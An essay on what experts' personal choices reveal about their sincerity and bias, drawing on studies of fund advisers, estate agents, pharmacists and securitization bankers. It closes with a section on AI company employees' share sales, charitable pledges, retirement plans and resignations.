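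Some advisers chose to learn their commission first, apparently expecting that this would make selfish advice easier to give, and it did. If they deceived themselves, they seem to have done so partly on purpose. Philosophers have long wondered whether that is possible, since knowing the plan ought to spoil it. But the advisers did not necessarily end up with a wishful belief. Those who chose to learn their commission first paid less attention to the ball whichever product it favoured, and there was only weak evidence that they discounted unwelcome balls more than welcome ones. They may have been more careless about the client than convinced by their own advice.

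### From the laboratory to a career

The amounts in these experiments were tiny, and most of the subjects were not advisers. A real adviser might earn $390 from a single sale, has years of contact with the client and could lose a licence for serious misconduct. Because of these differences, the laboratory percentages can't be used to estimate how many advisers deceive themselves, though the differences don't show that self-deception is weaker in the real job.

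Larger commissions might even produce less self-deception and more ordinary selfishness. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia reduced what advisers stood to gain from distorting their judgment, only 13% wanted to learn their commission first. When they increased the gain above its original level, that share did not rise to match. They suggest that advisers with more money at stake felt less moral conflict. Someone who would have to believe in the advice before misleading a client for 15 cents might do it knowingly for a year's salary.

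In experiments, commissions can also lead advisers to give bad advice they don't believe. In *Advice-Giving under Conflict of Interest*, Barneron and Yaniv (2023) asked online participants to recommend one of two cards to a stranger. One card paid the stranger 20 cents and the adviser 5 cents, and the other paid the stranger 6 cents and the adviser 10. Nobody could sincerely think the 6-cent card was better for the stranger, but 30.4% of advisers recommended it. Barneron and Yaniv then added a third card, which paid the stranger 1 cent and the adviser 10. Almost nobody recommended it, but the share of advisers recommending the 6-cent card rose to 52.4%.

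The study had only 88 usable participants, though Barneron and Yaniv found the effect again in a larger one. In fund sales, the effect probably helps explain why advisers feel comfortable recommending costly funds, rather than why they believe the funds are worth the cost. The Canadian advisers bought funds that were slightly cheaper than the median for their type. Advisers who compare a 2.4% fund with a 2.8% alternative can feel that they have done right by the client without concluding that 2.4% is worth paying.

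Professional training offers some protection, but advisers' own circumstances still affect their advice. Haliassos, Kosyakova and Otter (2024) found that professionals tailored their recommendations to the investor more than lay people did, but that professionals' own income and risk aversion also affected their recommendations more. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia could not verify that the professionals in their study were who they said they were.

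Laboratory evidence shows that money can change what people choose for themselves, without any new information, and that this change can outlast the payment. But judging a gamble attractive for ten minutes takes much less conviction than believing for a whole career that good fund managers beat the market after fees. The repetition and social support of a real job could make the larger belief easier to sustain, or twenty years of disappointing account statements could make it harder.

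### How believers can fill a profession

A firm can get sincere advisers by selection, without changing anyone's mind. If it hires people who already like active funds, it gets what Linnainmaa and colleagues call "sincere, but expensive, advice". A regulator who searched these advisers' emails for evidence of bad faith would find none, because they believe what they tell clients.

People who already believe in active funds may also choose to become advisers, since recommending those funds looks most useful to someone who thinks a skilled adviser can spot the next good manager. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia suggest that experts could also choose organisations by how strictly each one guards against bias, so a firm with weak safeguards might attract people who are comfortable with them.

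Finally, whether an adviser stays in the job depends on clients and commissions. An adviser who recommends cheap index funds earns little from each sale, and can lose business if the client realises after a year or two that the portfolio needs hardly any attention and stops paying for help. An adviser who believes in costly advice always has a reason to call. Believers may also be more convincing, and Linnainmaa and colleagues note that advisers may earn trust by holding the same funds as their clients.

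These three routes don't apply equally to the Canadian advisers, who were franchisees. Linnainmaa and colleagues say in a footnote that the market determined who could "attract and retain enough clients to survive". That is a good reason to doubt that hiring mattered much at these two dealers, but the other routes are still possible, and a market that pays commission can select advisers as effectively as a recruiter.

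A simple calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose 1,000 people become advisers in the same year. Half believe in active funds, half prefer index funds, and nobody ever changes their mind. In one version, all the believers build large practices while the sceptics never get more than a handful of clients. In the Canadian records, the annual survival rate is 98.9% for advisers with more than 100 clients and 81.2% for those with five or fewer. In a milder version, 95% of believers and 90% of sceptics survive each year.

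| Years since joining | Believers and sceptics left, large gap | Believers' share | Believers and sceptics left, small gap | Believers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 and 500 | 50% | 500 and 500 | 50% |
| 5 | 473 and 177 | 73% | 387 and 295 | 57% |
| 10 | 448 and 62 | 88% | 299 and 174 | 63% |
| 20 | 401 and 8 | 98% | 179 and 61 | 75% |

New recruits keep the profession more mixed than a single group of veterans would be. If 50 believers and 50 sceptics joined every year, believers would eventually make up about 94% of advisers under the large survival gap and 67% under the small one. The large gap surely overstates believers' advantage, because it compares advisers who have many clients with those who have few, and no one has shown that believers have more clients. The closest evidence is that Canadian advisers with expensive, undiversified portfolios had, if anything, more clients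 than others.

If index funds had paid the commission instead, the survival rates would swap, and the same 1,000 people would produce a profession of advisers who believe in index funds. None of them would hold that belief because of the money, but a client who asked ten of them for an independent opinion would still be told to buy the product that pays commission.

Because of selection, advice as a whole could improve without any adviser changing their beliefs, if different people could make a living from it. This also weakens the policy conclusion of Linnainmaa and colleagues, who argue that advisers with misguided beliefs would give better advice only if their beliefs changed, which is true of each individual adviser. In the milder version of the example, equal survival rates would return the profession to an even split as the veterans retired.

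However, so few Canadians owned index funds at the time that there may have been few sceptics for the profession to filter out. In that case, advisers could have held the same mistaken beliefs as the public, with selection playing little part, although fund companies and earlier advisers had spent years shaping those beliefs.

### What advisers' careers can tell apart

The Canadian records cover some people before they became advisers and others after they left. Each explanation of costly advice roughly predicts what these people should buy for themselves when they aren't advising.

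| Explanation | Before becoming an adviser | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser knows better and sells anyway | Cheaper funds, if they knew better by then | Cheaper funds |
| Self-deception on the job | No firm pattern | Expensive active funds |
| Selection of believers | Expensive active funds | Expensive active funds |
| A mistake unrelated to pay | Expensive active funds | Expensive active funds |

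After they left the job, advisers bought much the same expensive active funds as they had while advising. This is strong evidence against the cynical explanation, but no evidence against self-deception. Advisers who had deceived themselves would have the same motive to carry on as the people in Chen and Gesche's experiment, because switching to index funds on the day they left would suggest that the commission had swayed their judgment. Habit would also keep many of them in the same funds.

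Advisers' purchases before joining are more useful evidence. Commission cannot have caused a habit that came before it, so these advisers probably did not talk themselves into active funds while selling them. Their early purchases are consistent with both selection and an ordinary mistake. Comparing one person's purchases over time cannot separate the two, because in both cases the person already held the belief and kept it. Selection differs in that it also filters out sceptics, who may never apply or may leave after a year with few clients.

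But these people were already the dealers' clients before they became advisers, and some may have worked for the dealers in other jobs, so pay could have shaped their belief indirectly. An adviser might come to believe in active funds through years of earning commission, then sincerely pass that belief on to a client who later becomes an adviser. The new adviser would hold the belief without any self-deception, and no test that follows only one person would detect the influence of pay.

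Pay could also preserve a belief that it did not create. Suppose two friends both own active funds at 25, and one becomes an adviser and the other a dentist. At 40, they both read an article about fees. The dentist moves to index funds, but the adviser finds reasons to dismiss the article. Comparing the adviser's portfolio before and after taking the job would show no change, even though the job explains why the adviser kept the funds. Similarly, the lack of any trend over advisers' first ten years is evidence against a belief that grows steadily with each commission, but it does not show how the same people would have invested in another line of work.

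Separating these explanations would require a study that begins before advisers are trained. Researchers could ask applicants what they believe about active and index funds, then follow those who take the job, those who turn it down and those who soon quit. Self-deception would move the advisers' answers away from those of similar people who went elsewhere, while selection would leave individual answers unchanged as the sceptics left. If a firm were willing to assign recruits to salary or commission by lottery, the results could settle much of what remained uncertain.

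## What an expert's own choices can prove

Clients can ask advisers how they invest their own money. If an adviser owns the funds they recommend, most people would see that as a good reason to trust them. *Advice versus choice* (Dana and Cain, 2015), a review of why people advise others to do things they don't do themselves, suggests that "What would you do?" may be a better question than "What should I do?" A study presented at a 2013 conference reported that retirement-plan consultants choose similar funds for their clients and their own staff. Reuter (2013), in *7-Minute Discussion of "Do 401k Plan Advisors Take Their Own Advice?"*, called the resemblance "reassuring".

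### From conduct to trust

Getting from what an adviser buys to whether the adviser is right takes three steps:

1. The adviser buys what they recommend, so the advice is sincere.
2. The advice is sincere, so the belief behind it is disinterested.
3. The belief is disinterested, so it is accurate.

The step from conduct to sincerity is usually sound, as long as an insincere adviser would probably have bought something else.

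An adviser's sincerity does not prove that the advice is unbiased by pay. If pay has shaped what an adviser believes, that belief will guide the adviser's own purchases as well as the advice. Laboratory subjects who had been offered a bonus for recommending an investment were more likely to choose it for themselves after the bonus was no longer offered. Dana and Cain point to similar evidence from medicine, where gifts from industry bias doctors' treatment decisions without the doctors noticing.

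A disinterested belief need not be accurate either. Nobody pays amateur investors to chase last year's winners, and many of them do it anyway.

Advisers who risk their own savings on the advice they give probably believe in it, but people often take their choice as proof that the advice is good. Someone with money at stake does have a reason to check. The Canadian advisers had that reason too, yet Linnainmaa and colleagues found that the advisers' own accounts trailed passive benchmarks by about 3% a year. Former advisers kept buying much the same kind of fund. Slow growth is easy to miss without a second account to compare it with.

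### The four explanations in numbers

Imagine 1,000 advisers who all give costly advice, with 250 fitting each of the four explanations. Suppose that an adviser who knows better has a 0.2 chance of owning the funds they recommend, perhaps for show or out of laziness. The chance is 0.9 for everyone else, since even a sincere adviser may have different needs from the client. These figures are illustrative.

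| Explanation | Advisers | Own what they recommend | Share before checking | Share of those who own it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows better and sells anyway | 250 | 50 | 25% | 7% |
| Mistaken for reasons unrelated to pay | 250 | 225 | 25% | 31% |
| Pay has bent the belief | 250 | 225 | 25% | 31% |
| Pay has selected a believer | 250 | 225 | 25% | 31% |

Learning that an adviser owns the funds therefore raises the chance that the advice is sincere from 75% to 93%, but lowers the chance that pay played some part only from 75% to 69%. Pay is involved in every explanation except the unrelated mistake, so it played a part for 750 of the original 1,000 advisers and 500 of the 725 who own the funds.

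An adviser's own purchases cannot show which of the three sincere explanations is correct, because all three predict the same purchases. More evidence of the same kind would not distinguish them either. If a second, independent check also found that the adviser's purchases matched the advice, the probability that the adviser is a knowing seller would fall below 2%, but the probability of each sincere explanation would rise only to about 33%.

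All 1,000 of these advisers give costly advice, but a real client doesn't know whether the advice is good. If we add another 1,000 advisers who sincerely give good advice and also have a 0.9 chance of following it themselves, a client who picks an adviser at random has a 50% chance of getting good advice. Among advisers who own what they recommend, 900 give good advice and 725 give costly advice, so checking for ownership raises the chance to 55%. A perfect lie detector that removed every adviser who knowingly gives costly advice would raise it only to 57%.

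The check is worth more to a client who mainly fears dishonesty, because a match with the adviser's own account is more reassuring when more of the bad advice comes from people who know it is bad. If 800 of the 1,000 costly advisers knew their advice was bad and the other 200 were sincerely mistaken, a match would raise the chance of good advice from 50% to 73%.

### Experts who treat their own property differently

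The 0.2 in the example is based on the assumption that experts who know better usually act on it when their own money is at stake. American estate agents seem to. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared homes that agents sold for clients with homes they sold for themselves. After adjustment for recorded differences, the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. The study covered about 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago, roughly 3,300 of them agents' own homes, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*

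The selling agent typically keeps 1.5% of the price after paying a share of the fee to their firm. On a $300,000 home, an extra 3.7% is $11,100. The agent would get about $167 of that for another week and a half of work. An agent who owns the home keeps most of the $11,100.

Agents' homes may be nicer in ways the records don't show, and agents may be in less of a hurry to move. The study also compares two groups of homes, whereas the Canadian researchers could compare each adviser with that adviser's own clients. Still, the result suggests that agents know how to get a better price and are less likely to do it when doing so earns them $167. It also shows that a profession can fail this kind of test, which makes passing it more meaningful.

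The retirement-plan consultants whom Reuter discussed fell somewhere in between. They help American employers choose the funds in a 401(k) plan, the usual workplace retirement account. *Do 401k plan advisors take their own advice?* (Dvorak, 2014) compared the plans of consultants' clients with the plans that consultants offered their own employees. The two sets of plans tended to contain identical funds, and clients of the same consultant tended to add and drop the same funds.

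However, the funds found only in clients' plans had higher expense ratios than the funds in consultants' own plans. Consultants' pay often depends on the expense ratios of their clients' funds, and Dvorak concludes that the pattern is consistent with misaligned incentives, though some clients may have asked for expensive funds. (In Canada, the funds that only clients bought cost about the same as those that advisers bought too.) An employer who asked "Do you use these funds yourselves?" could have heard a truthful "Mostly, yes" and learned nothing about the funds where the consultant's interests differed from the employer's.

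Fund companies also choose funds for their own employees' retirement plans. Union College's *Mutual funds*, an article about research by Dvorak and Norbu, reports that these companies mostly offer their own funds. This is weak evidence that they think their funds are the best, because a company earns fees on its employees' savings and might be embarrassed to offer them a rival's products. The exceptions are more informative, because a company that includes outside funds presumably gives up some fees. Companies whose own funds had higher expense ratios were the most likely to include them.

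### What pharmacists know about aspirin

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own brand for $1.99. Both had the same dose of the same active ingredient. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, asked whether people who know more about such products still pay extra for the brand. They combined American households' purchase records for 2004 to 2011 with a survey of the shoppers' knowledge and jobs.

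| Purchases that went to store brands | Experts | Average household |
|---|---|---|
| Headache remedies | 91% (pharmacists) | 74% |
| Salt, sugar and baking soda | 77% (chefs) | 60% |

The gap shrank but remained large when Bronnenberg and colleagues compared people with similar incomes who shopped at the same chain at the same time. It was also sizable among people who were not currently working, which suggests that staff discounts don't fully explain why pharmacists bought store brands.

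This study uses the experts' purchases as evidence about the product, while the others compare the purchases with the experts' advice. If people who understand aspirin rarely pay for Bayer, the brand probably isn't worth the extra money to anyone else. That conclusion depends on the experts being right. If the same were assumed of the Canadian advisers, 83% of whom rated their own financial knowledge as high, their purchases would prove that a fund charging 2.4% is worth the price.

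Pharmacists deserve more trust on this point because researchers tested their knowledge separately. In the survey, pharmacists correctly named 89% of the active ingredients in well-known headache remedies, compared with 59% for the average respondent. Among shoppers who could name every ingredient and thought store brands were just as safe, occupation made little difference to what they bought. This suggests that pharmacists chose store brands because of what they knew, rather than because of thrift or some other trait they share.

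The effect was also mostly limited to what each group knew about. Health workers were no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt or sugar, though chefs bought more store-brand headache remedies. Across 241 types of food and drink, being a chef reduced the probability of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. So even experts are willing to pay for some grocery brands, perhaps because those brands taste better.

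### Bankers who bought houses

During the American housing boom, banks bundled mortgages into bonds and sold them to investors, a business called securitization. House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell more than 30% by the end of 2011. Many people suspected that the bankers had known a crash was coming and sold the bonds anyway.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used bankers' own home purchases and sales to test whether the bankers saw the housing crash coming. They picked 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and traced their property dealings through public records. They compared these managers with 400 analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. Managers who expected a crash should have sold homes during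 the boom, or at least avoided buying more.

| | Securitization managers | Company analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second homes or more expensive homes bought in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Homes sold and not replaced in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Effect of trading homes on total return, 2000–2010 | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

The last row compares each group's return with what it would have earned by keeping the homes it owned in 2000 and never trading. After adjustment for age, the managers clearly bought more homes than the analysts in 2005 and lost more by trading, but the differences between the managers and the lawyers were less certain.

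Bonuses could explain some of the buying, since the managers' incomes rose during the boom. But the analysts' incomes rose too, and the managers did not buy more cautiously relative to income. They also did not borrow unusually large shares of the price, which would have left more of the risk with the lender. Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, and some managers might have bet against housing there, though this was hard to do at the time. The managers were also unlikely to be subprime borrowers, so their home purchases are better evidence of their view of house prices in general than of their view of the risky loans in the bonds.

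The evidence is still strong that the typical manager didn't expect a crash, but incentives may have produced that belief. Cheng and colleagues say in a footnote that bad incentives can distort beliefs, that their findings are consistent with this, and that their tests can't show why the managers failed to see the crash coming. Marginal Revolution's blog post about the study, *Further evidence that the housing crisis was about screwy beliefs, not moral hazard* (2014), goes further than the study because its title presents beliefs and moral hazard (taking risks because somebody else will bear the losses) as competing explanations.

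One comparison in the study fits that possibility. Managers at firms that issued the bonds lost about 6 percentage points more by trading homes than those who worked for investors. The issuers' managers arguably had the most to gain from believing that house prices would hold up. But optimists may also have preferred those jobs, and managers who lost them in the crash may have had to sell their homes at a bad time.

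Comparing people with similar knowledge but different pay would help. In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) report that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitization managers did. This hints that someone close to the housing market could have seen trouble coming, but luck could easily explain the difference over a single boom and crash.

### Honest advisers who don't follow their own advice

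If following their own advice is evidence that experts believe it, not following it must be evidence that they don't, but people can easily make too much of this. Dana and Cain describe a survey in which female obstetricians and gynaecologists told patients to start breast screening earlier, and have it more often, than they did themselves. Some may have wanted payment for referrals or protection from lawsuits. Others may have given good advice and put off their own appointments, or exaggerated the urgency because they expected patients to delay. They may also have worried more about their patients than about themselves.

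People often seem to worry more about other people's losses than about their own. Dana and Cain cite an analysis of 18 studies in which people took fewer risks when choosing for somebody else, almost entirely when that person could lose something. People may feel others' losses more strongly than others' gains. They may also fear blame, because clients will complain about a loss but may never notice a missed gain. Advisers who want to stay on good terms with a client therefore have a reason to be too cautious even if nobody pays them to be. For social risks, however, such as asking someone on a date, people tend to advise others to be bolder than they are themselves.

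In the example of 1,000 costly advisers, 200 of those who knew better did not own what they recommended, compared with 75 of the rest. Such a mismatch therefore raised the probability that an adviser knew better from 25% to 73%. But if extra caution and different circumstances gave sincere advisers a 0.4 chance of a mismatch instead of 0.1, 300 of them would have one, and a mismatch would raise the probability only to 40%.

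How the adviser's choices differ from the client's also matters. A sincere adviser might well choose safer investments for a client than for themselves, and the Canadian advisers did report a higher tolerance for risk than their clients. But caution doesn't explain putting the client in a more expensive version of the same investment. A mismatch is most suspicious when it earns the adviser money without making the client's investments safer or better suited to their needs.

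Caution could explain some of the difference between how estate agents sell their own homes and how they sell their clients'. Accepting today's offer is the safe choice, since a better one may never come, and it also saves the agent work. An agent could sincerely recommend it to an anxious client and still hold out for more on their own home.

Asking advisers "What would you do?" is sensible if they are being too cautious, because it prompts them to reveal the choice they think best. It is less useful if they hold a mistaken belief, because many Canadian advisers could have truthfully replied that they owned the fund themselves. An adviser's own choice may also not suit the client. A 40-year-old adviser can wait for shares to recover, but a client who retires next year may not be able to.

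### When conduct is good evidence

An expert's conduct is most informative when the expert bears all the consequences of being wrong, gains nothing from the act itself, acts where nobody is watching, and held the view before anyone paid them for it. Real cases rarely meet all four conditions.

The cost has to be large enough to matter to the expert. Cheng and colleagues chose homes partly because a home is a large share of most households' wealth. An adviser with a valuable house and a good pension who puts $2,000 into a fund has risked very little. The expert must also bear the cost. Homeowners who can walk away from a mortgage leave part of the loss with the lender, so Cheng and colleagues checked whether the managers had favoured states where lenders can't pursue borrowers for the rest of the debt, and found little sign that they had.

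An expert's choice is weaker evidence of belief when the expert had another reason to make it. Canadian advisers got commission back on their own purchases, which gave them a reason to buy the funds that paid it. People may buy a home to live in even if they expect prices to fall, so Cheng and colleagues concentrated on purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive homes. They also avoided using managers' purchases of their own company's shares, since people may buy those out of loyalty.

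Privacy matters because an expert can use a visible purchase as advertising, so owning a fund proves less the more an adviser talks about it. If the prospect of winning clients' trust raised the probability that a knowing seller owns the funds from 0.2 to 0.6, then 150 of the 250 knowing sellers would own them. A match between an adviser's holdings and advice would then lower the probability that the adviser knew better from 25% to only 18%.

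What an expert gives up or gains by a choice, and whether the choice was private, help to establish sincerity. When the expert first held the belief is better evidence of whether pay shaped it. Suppose records show that an adviser who owns the funds today was already buying them before anyone paid them to sell anything. Suppose also that the chance of such early purchases is 0.9 if the adviser was mistaken for reasons unrelated to pay or if pay selected someone who already believed, and 0.3 under the other two explanations. The probability that pay shaped the belief then falls from 31% to 14%. The probabilities of an unrelated mistake and of selection both rise to about 42%. They remain equal because telling the two explanations apart requires knowing about the sceptics who never became advisers.

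Even an expert who meets every condition could be wrong. Pharmacists' own choices of aspirin are convincing because pharmacists also know what is in it, and researchers could check that without looking at what pharmacists buy.

### Does it matter where a belief came from?

A belief can be true whatever caused it. If a firm pays its advisers to believe in index funds, their belief is no less accurate. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim merely because of its origin. Rejecting beliefs this way would also be impractical, because everyone's beliefs have causes. The finance professors who favour index funds learned the case for them from other professors, and also had their careers to consider.

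A commission doesn't prove that the advice is wrong. A client who can follow the reasons for the advice has no need to ask about anyone's motives. The arithmetic of fees, for example, is the same whether it comes from a professor or from a salesperson who earns a bonus on index funds.

Most clients hire an adviser because they can't check the reasons for a recommendation themselves, so they treat the adviser's belief as evidence. It is useful evidence only if the adviser would probably have believed something else had the truth been different. Suppose a client thinks a fund has a 50% chance of being worth its price. If advisers believe in 90% of the funds that are worth it and 30% of those that aren't, hearing that an adviser believes in this one should raise the client's estimate to 75%. If commission makes advisers 90% likely to believe in the fund either way, the estimate should stay at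 50%.

Selection has the same effect. If the profession keeps only advisers who believe in their own advice, the client will meet a believer whether or not the fund is any good.

Learning that pay produced a belief therefore gives the client a reason to set the adviser's opinion aside, but no reason to believe the opposite. The estimate goes back to 50%, not to zero. People can lose money by getting this wrong. In an experimental game that Dana and Cain describe, players earned money by coordinating their choices. When an adviser recommended a strategy that also benefited the adviser, the players often failed to coordinate and lost money. Players who received no advice were more likely to choose that strategy and earned more.

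## What AI employees' personal conduct shows about their judgment

Most people can't judge for themselves how fast AI will advance or how dangerous it will become, so they rely partly on the people who build it, much as clients rely on financial advisers. Those people have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined stake of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, or about $18 million if the total includes the seven founders' shares.

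AI employees who have a lot to gain from their company might be inclined to think well of it, so people look at what they do with their own money and lives. An adviser who buys the fund they recommend is acting on the same belief they express to clients. The connection is weaker for AI employees, whose conduct usually reflects how powerful they think AI will be or what they think the company is worth. The public also wants to know whether the company is right to build AI.

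| Conduct | Belief it most directly expresses | Does pay encourage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping company shares | The shares are worth more than today's price | Yes |
| Pledging shares to charity | The money will do more good if given away | Partly, through matched donations and a better reputation |
| Not saving for retirement | Savings will be useless or unnecessary by then | Very little, though wealth makes it cheap |
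| Resigning and giving up shares | Leaving, or speaking freely, matters more than the money | No |

The four explanations of costly advice apply to advice that is known to be poor. Nobody yet knows whether AI employees' beliefs about the future are wrong, so there is also a fifth possibility, that some of these employees are right.

### Keeping shares

*Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (Bloomberg, February 2026) reported that Anthropic planned to let some employees sell shares to investors. Many chose not to sell when the offer came. *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (SightsIn Plus, 2026) took this as a sign of "robust optimism in the company's trajectory".

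The optimism was well founded. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T*, reports that within days of the $6 billion sale closing, Anthropic disclosed that its revenue was running at over $30 billion a year, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. A month after the sale, private trading implied a value of $1 trillion, so the shares employees had kept had roughly tripled in value. But some of these employees may have expected the revenue figures, which takes no special judgment about where AI is heading.

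Being right about the share price also does not show that the company is being careful. An adviser who knows that a fund is a bad deal has good reason not to buy it, but an AI employee who privately thinks the company is reckless has no such reason to sell, because the shares can keep rising as long as other investors will pay more. Keeping shares is therefore consistent with all four explanations, including the one in which the employee knows the company is not being careful.

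Holding shares also takes less of a decision than an adviser's purchase. Employees receive shares as part of their pay, so they can build up a large holding without doing anything, and often they have no choice. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) sets out the restrictions that followed the November sale. Employees could sell 10% of their locked-up shares from the first trade and can sell another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. Someone with 10,000 locked-up shares could sell only 1,000 on the first day, so keeping the other 9,000 wasn't evidence of what they believed. Employees below the top ranks don't have to report their trades, so outsiders can't tell how many sold even the 10%. The spring sale is better evidence because employees who took no part in it could have sold shares.

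Keeping shares also adds to an AI employee's conflict of interest. An adviser who buys an expensive fund loses money if the fund performs poorly, which is a reason to reconsider the advice. An employee who keeps shares gains more if the company grows, however that growth affects other people, and so has a stronger incentive to believe that it should grow.

Selling shares is just as hard to interpret. Each of Anthropic's founders sold about $280 million of shares in the November offering. Novaknown puts the sale at about 1.4% of the shares of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and each founder still had about 237 million shares, worth some $19 billion. A sale that small could reflect a loss of confidence, but it would also be sensible for anyone with nearly all their wealth in one company.

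The closest parallel to an adviser's purchase is the one by Chris Liddell, a director, who bought 60,240 shares at the offering price of $83, for about $5 million. Buying at that price was partly a privilege, because public trading opened at $111.50, which gave him a paper gain of about $1.7 million. The price fell below $83 within four trading sessions.

### Pledging shares to charity

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. If they all keep the pledge, each will still have about $4 billion at that price. Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges are therefore more like an adviser's announced plan to buy a fund than an actual purchase.

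There is some evidence that the interest in giving came before the wealth. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) recounts a car journey that Amodei and another founder, Jared Kaplan, spent discussing how to find the charities that help most, when both were doctoral students. In 2025 Kaplan joked about how "much largesse" two students had to give away. The story is Kaplan's own recollection from years later, but it is modest and easy to believe.

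About half of employees also pledge shares through a donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for each pledged by newer staff, so a long-serving employee who pledges $100 of stock directs $400 to charity. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion. Some of it will go into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying the money out. Donors can't take the money back, so a gift to one of these funds is much better evidence of generosity than a revocable promise.

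An employee who gives generously is less likely to be misleading the public to get rich. Generosity is weaker evidence that the employee's view of the company is disinterested, because the gift is worth more if the share price rises. Someone who plans to spend $10 million of stock on malaria nets has a reason to believe that Anthropic should keep growing, and may be more comfortable with that reason than with wanting to buy a yacht. People deceive themselves partly to keep thinking well of themselves, so an unselfish motive might distort judgment more easily than a selfish one. Pay could still have biased the donor's belief, or attracted someone who already held it.

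The company's own giving has the same feature. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by another 50%. The pledge may also have helped its reputation. Rao (2026) notes in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that the company was preparing to sell shares while public reactions to AI were growing more negative.

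### Retirement and family plans

Pay does not explain well why someone would stop saving for retirement. The best-known recent example is Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who criticizes AI companies and does not work for one. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

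Not saving for retirement can reflect opposite beliefs about AI. Pujol (2026), in *Je n’épargne pas pour ma retraite*, contrasts Soares with Elon Musk, who runs an AI company and has also told people not to worry about saving for retirement, because he expects AI to bring abundance. But some people who expect upheaval save more. Annapurna (2026) asked *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on LessWrong, a forum where many users expect AI to transform the world soon. One person replied that they were being more careful with money, and argued that even someone who saw an 80% chance of dying within two years would need a plan for the other 20%.

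How much employees risk by skipping 401(k) contributions also depends on their wealth. In 2026, American employees under 50 could contribute at most $24,500 of their own pay. Skipping that is a serious gamble for most workers but a trivial one for somebody with $18 million in shares.

A Business Insider feature by Rob Price, republished in Chinese by Huxiu as *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), describes people in the AI world who were spending their retirement savings or freezing large numbers of eggs. Henry, a pseudonymous researcher at a small safety-focused AI lab, told Price he saw about a 50% chance that AI would threaten humanity's survival within a few years. He was planning a home shelter against engineered diseases, gave a third of his income to AI safety charities and had vowed not to date so that he could concentrate on the work.

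The shelter is the weakest evidence that Henry believes what he says. It would cost under $10,000, including three years of food. Someone who valued their life at $10 million would find that worth paying for a one-in-a-thousand chance that the shelter would save them, so even a person with modest fears might build one. The donations and the vow are much harder to explain unless Henry believes what he says. They make it very unlikely that he knows better, but his belief could still be an ordinary mistake. He may also have taken the job because he already held that belief, or have grown surer of it among colleagues who do the same work.

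A Cold War case shows that such sincerity does not guarantee good judgment. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Ellsberg and a colleague, Alain Enthoven, both in their late twenties, turned down a very generous retirement plan because they expected a nuclear war before they could collect. They were wrong, even though they gave up money, had no client to impress and had seen secret intelligence.

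Ellsberg lived to 92, but that doesn't prove he was foolish to worry, since the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in 1962. His access to secrets did not make his forecast more reliable, though, because the intelligence that alarmed him had greatly exaggerated the Soviet missile force, and his colleagues believed it too.

Nielsen also mentions a report that AI researchers have taken up smoking to signal their belief that AI will cure cancer in time. This is weaker evidence than Ellsberg's pension, because the smoking is partly a display and a smoker who changes their mind next year can quit before most of the harm is done.

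### Resigning at a cost

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as AI approached human abilities. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, although he understood that refusing would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. The agreements became public in May. OpenAI then said it would not take back shares that former employees had already earned, and Kokotajlo kept his.

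He didn't know that when he made the choice, so the choice is still strong evidence that he was sincere. He stood to gain financially by staying, or at least by leaving quietly, so it is also good evidence that OpenAI's money had not produced his view of the company. He could still have been wrong for unrelated reasons. Selection could also play a part, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to take jobs studying its risks.

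In 2025 Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. His reputation now depends partly on such warnings, so his later statements are less clearly disinterested than his resignation was. Still, he told Price that he had less money each year, which is consistent with believing he won't need it.

A resignation is evidence about the person who leaves. Colleagues who stay may disagree with them, need the income or think they can do more good from inside the company. But departures change the average opinion of those who remain. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 employees are worried about its course and half of them quit. The worried share falls from 30% to about 18% without anyone changing their mind.

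### Who pays if the employee is wrong

A Canadian adviser with $50,000 in an expensive fund bears the whole loss on that money. AI employees, by contrast, keep their salaries and shares while other people bear most of any public harm from their work.

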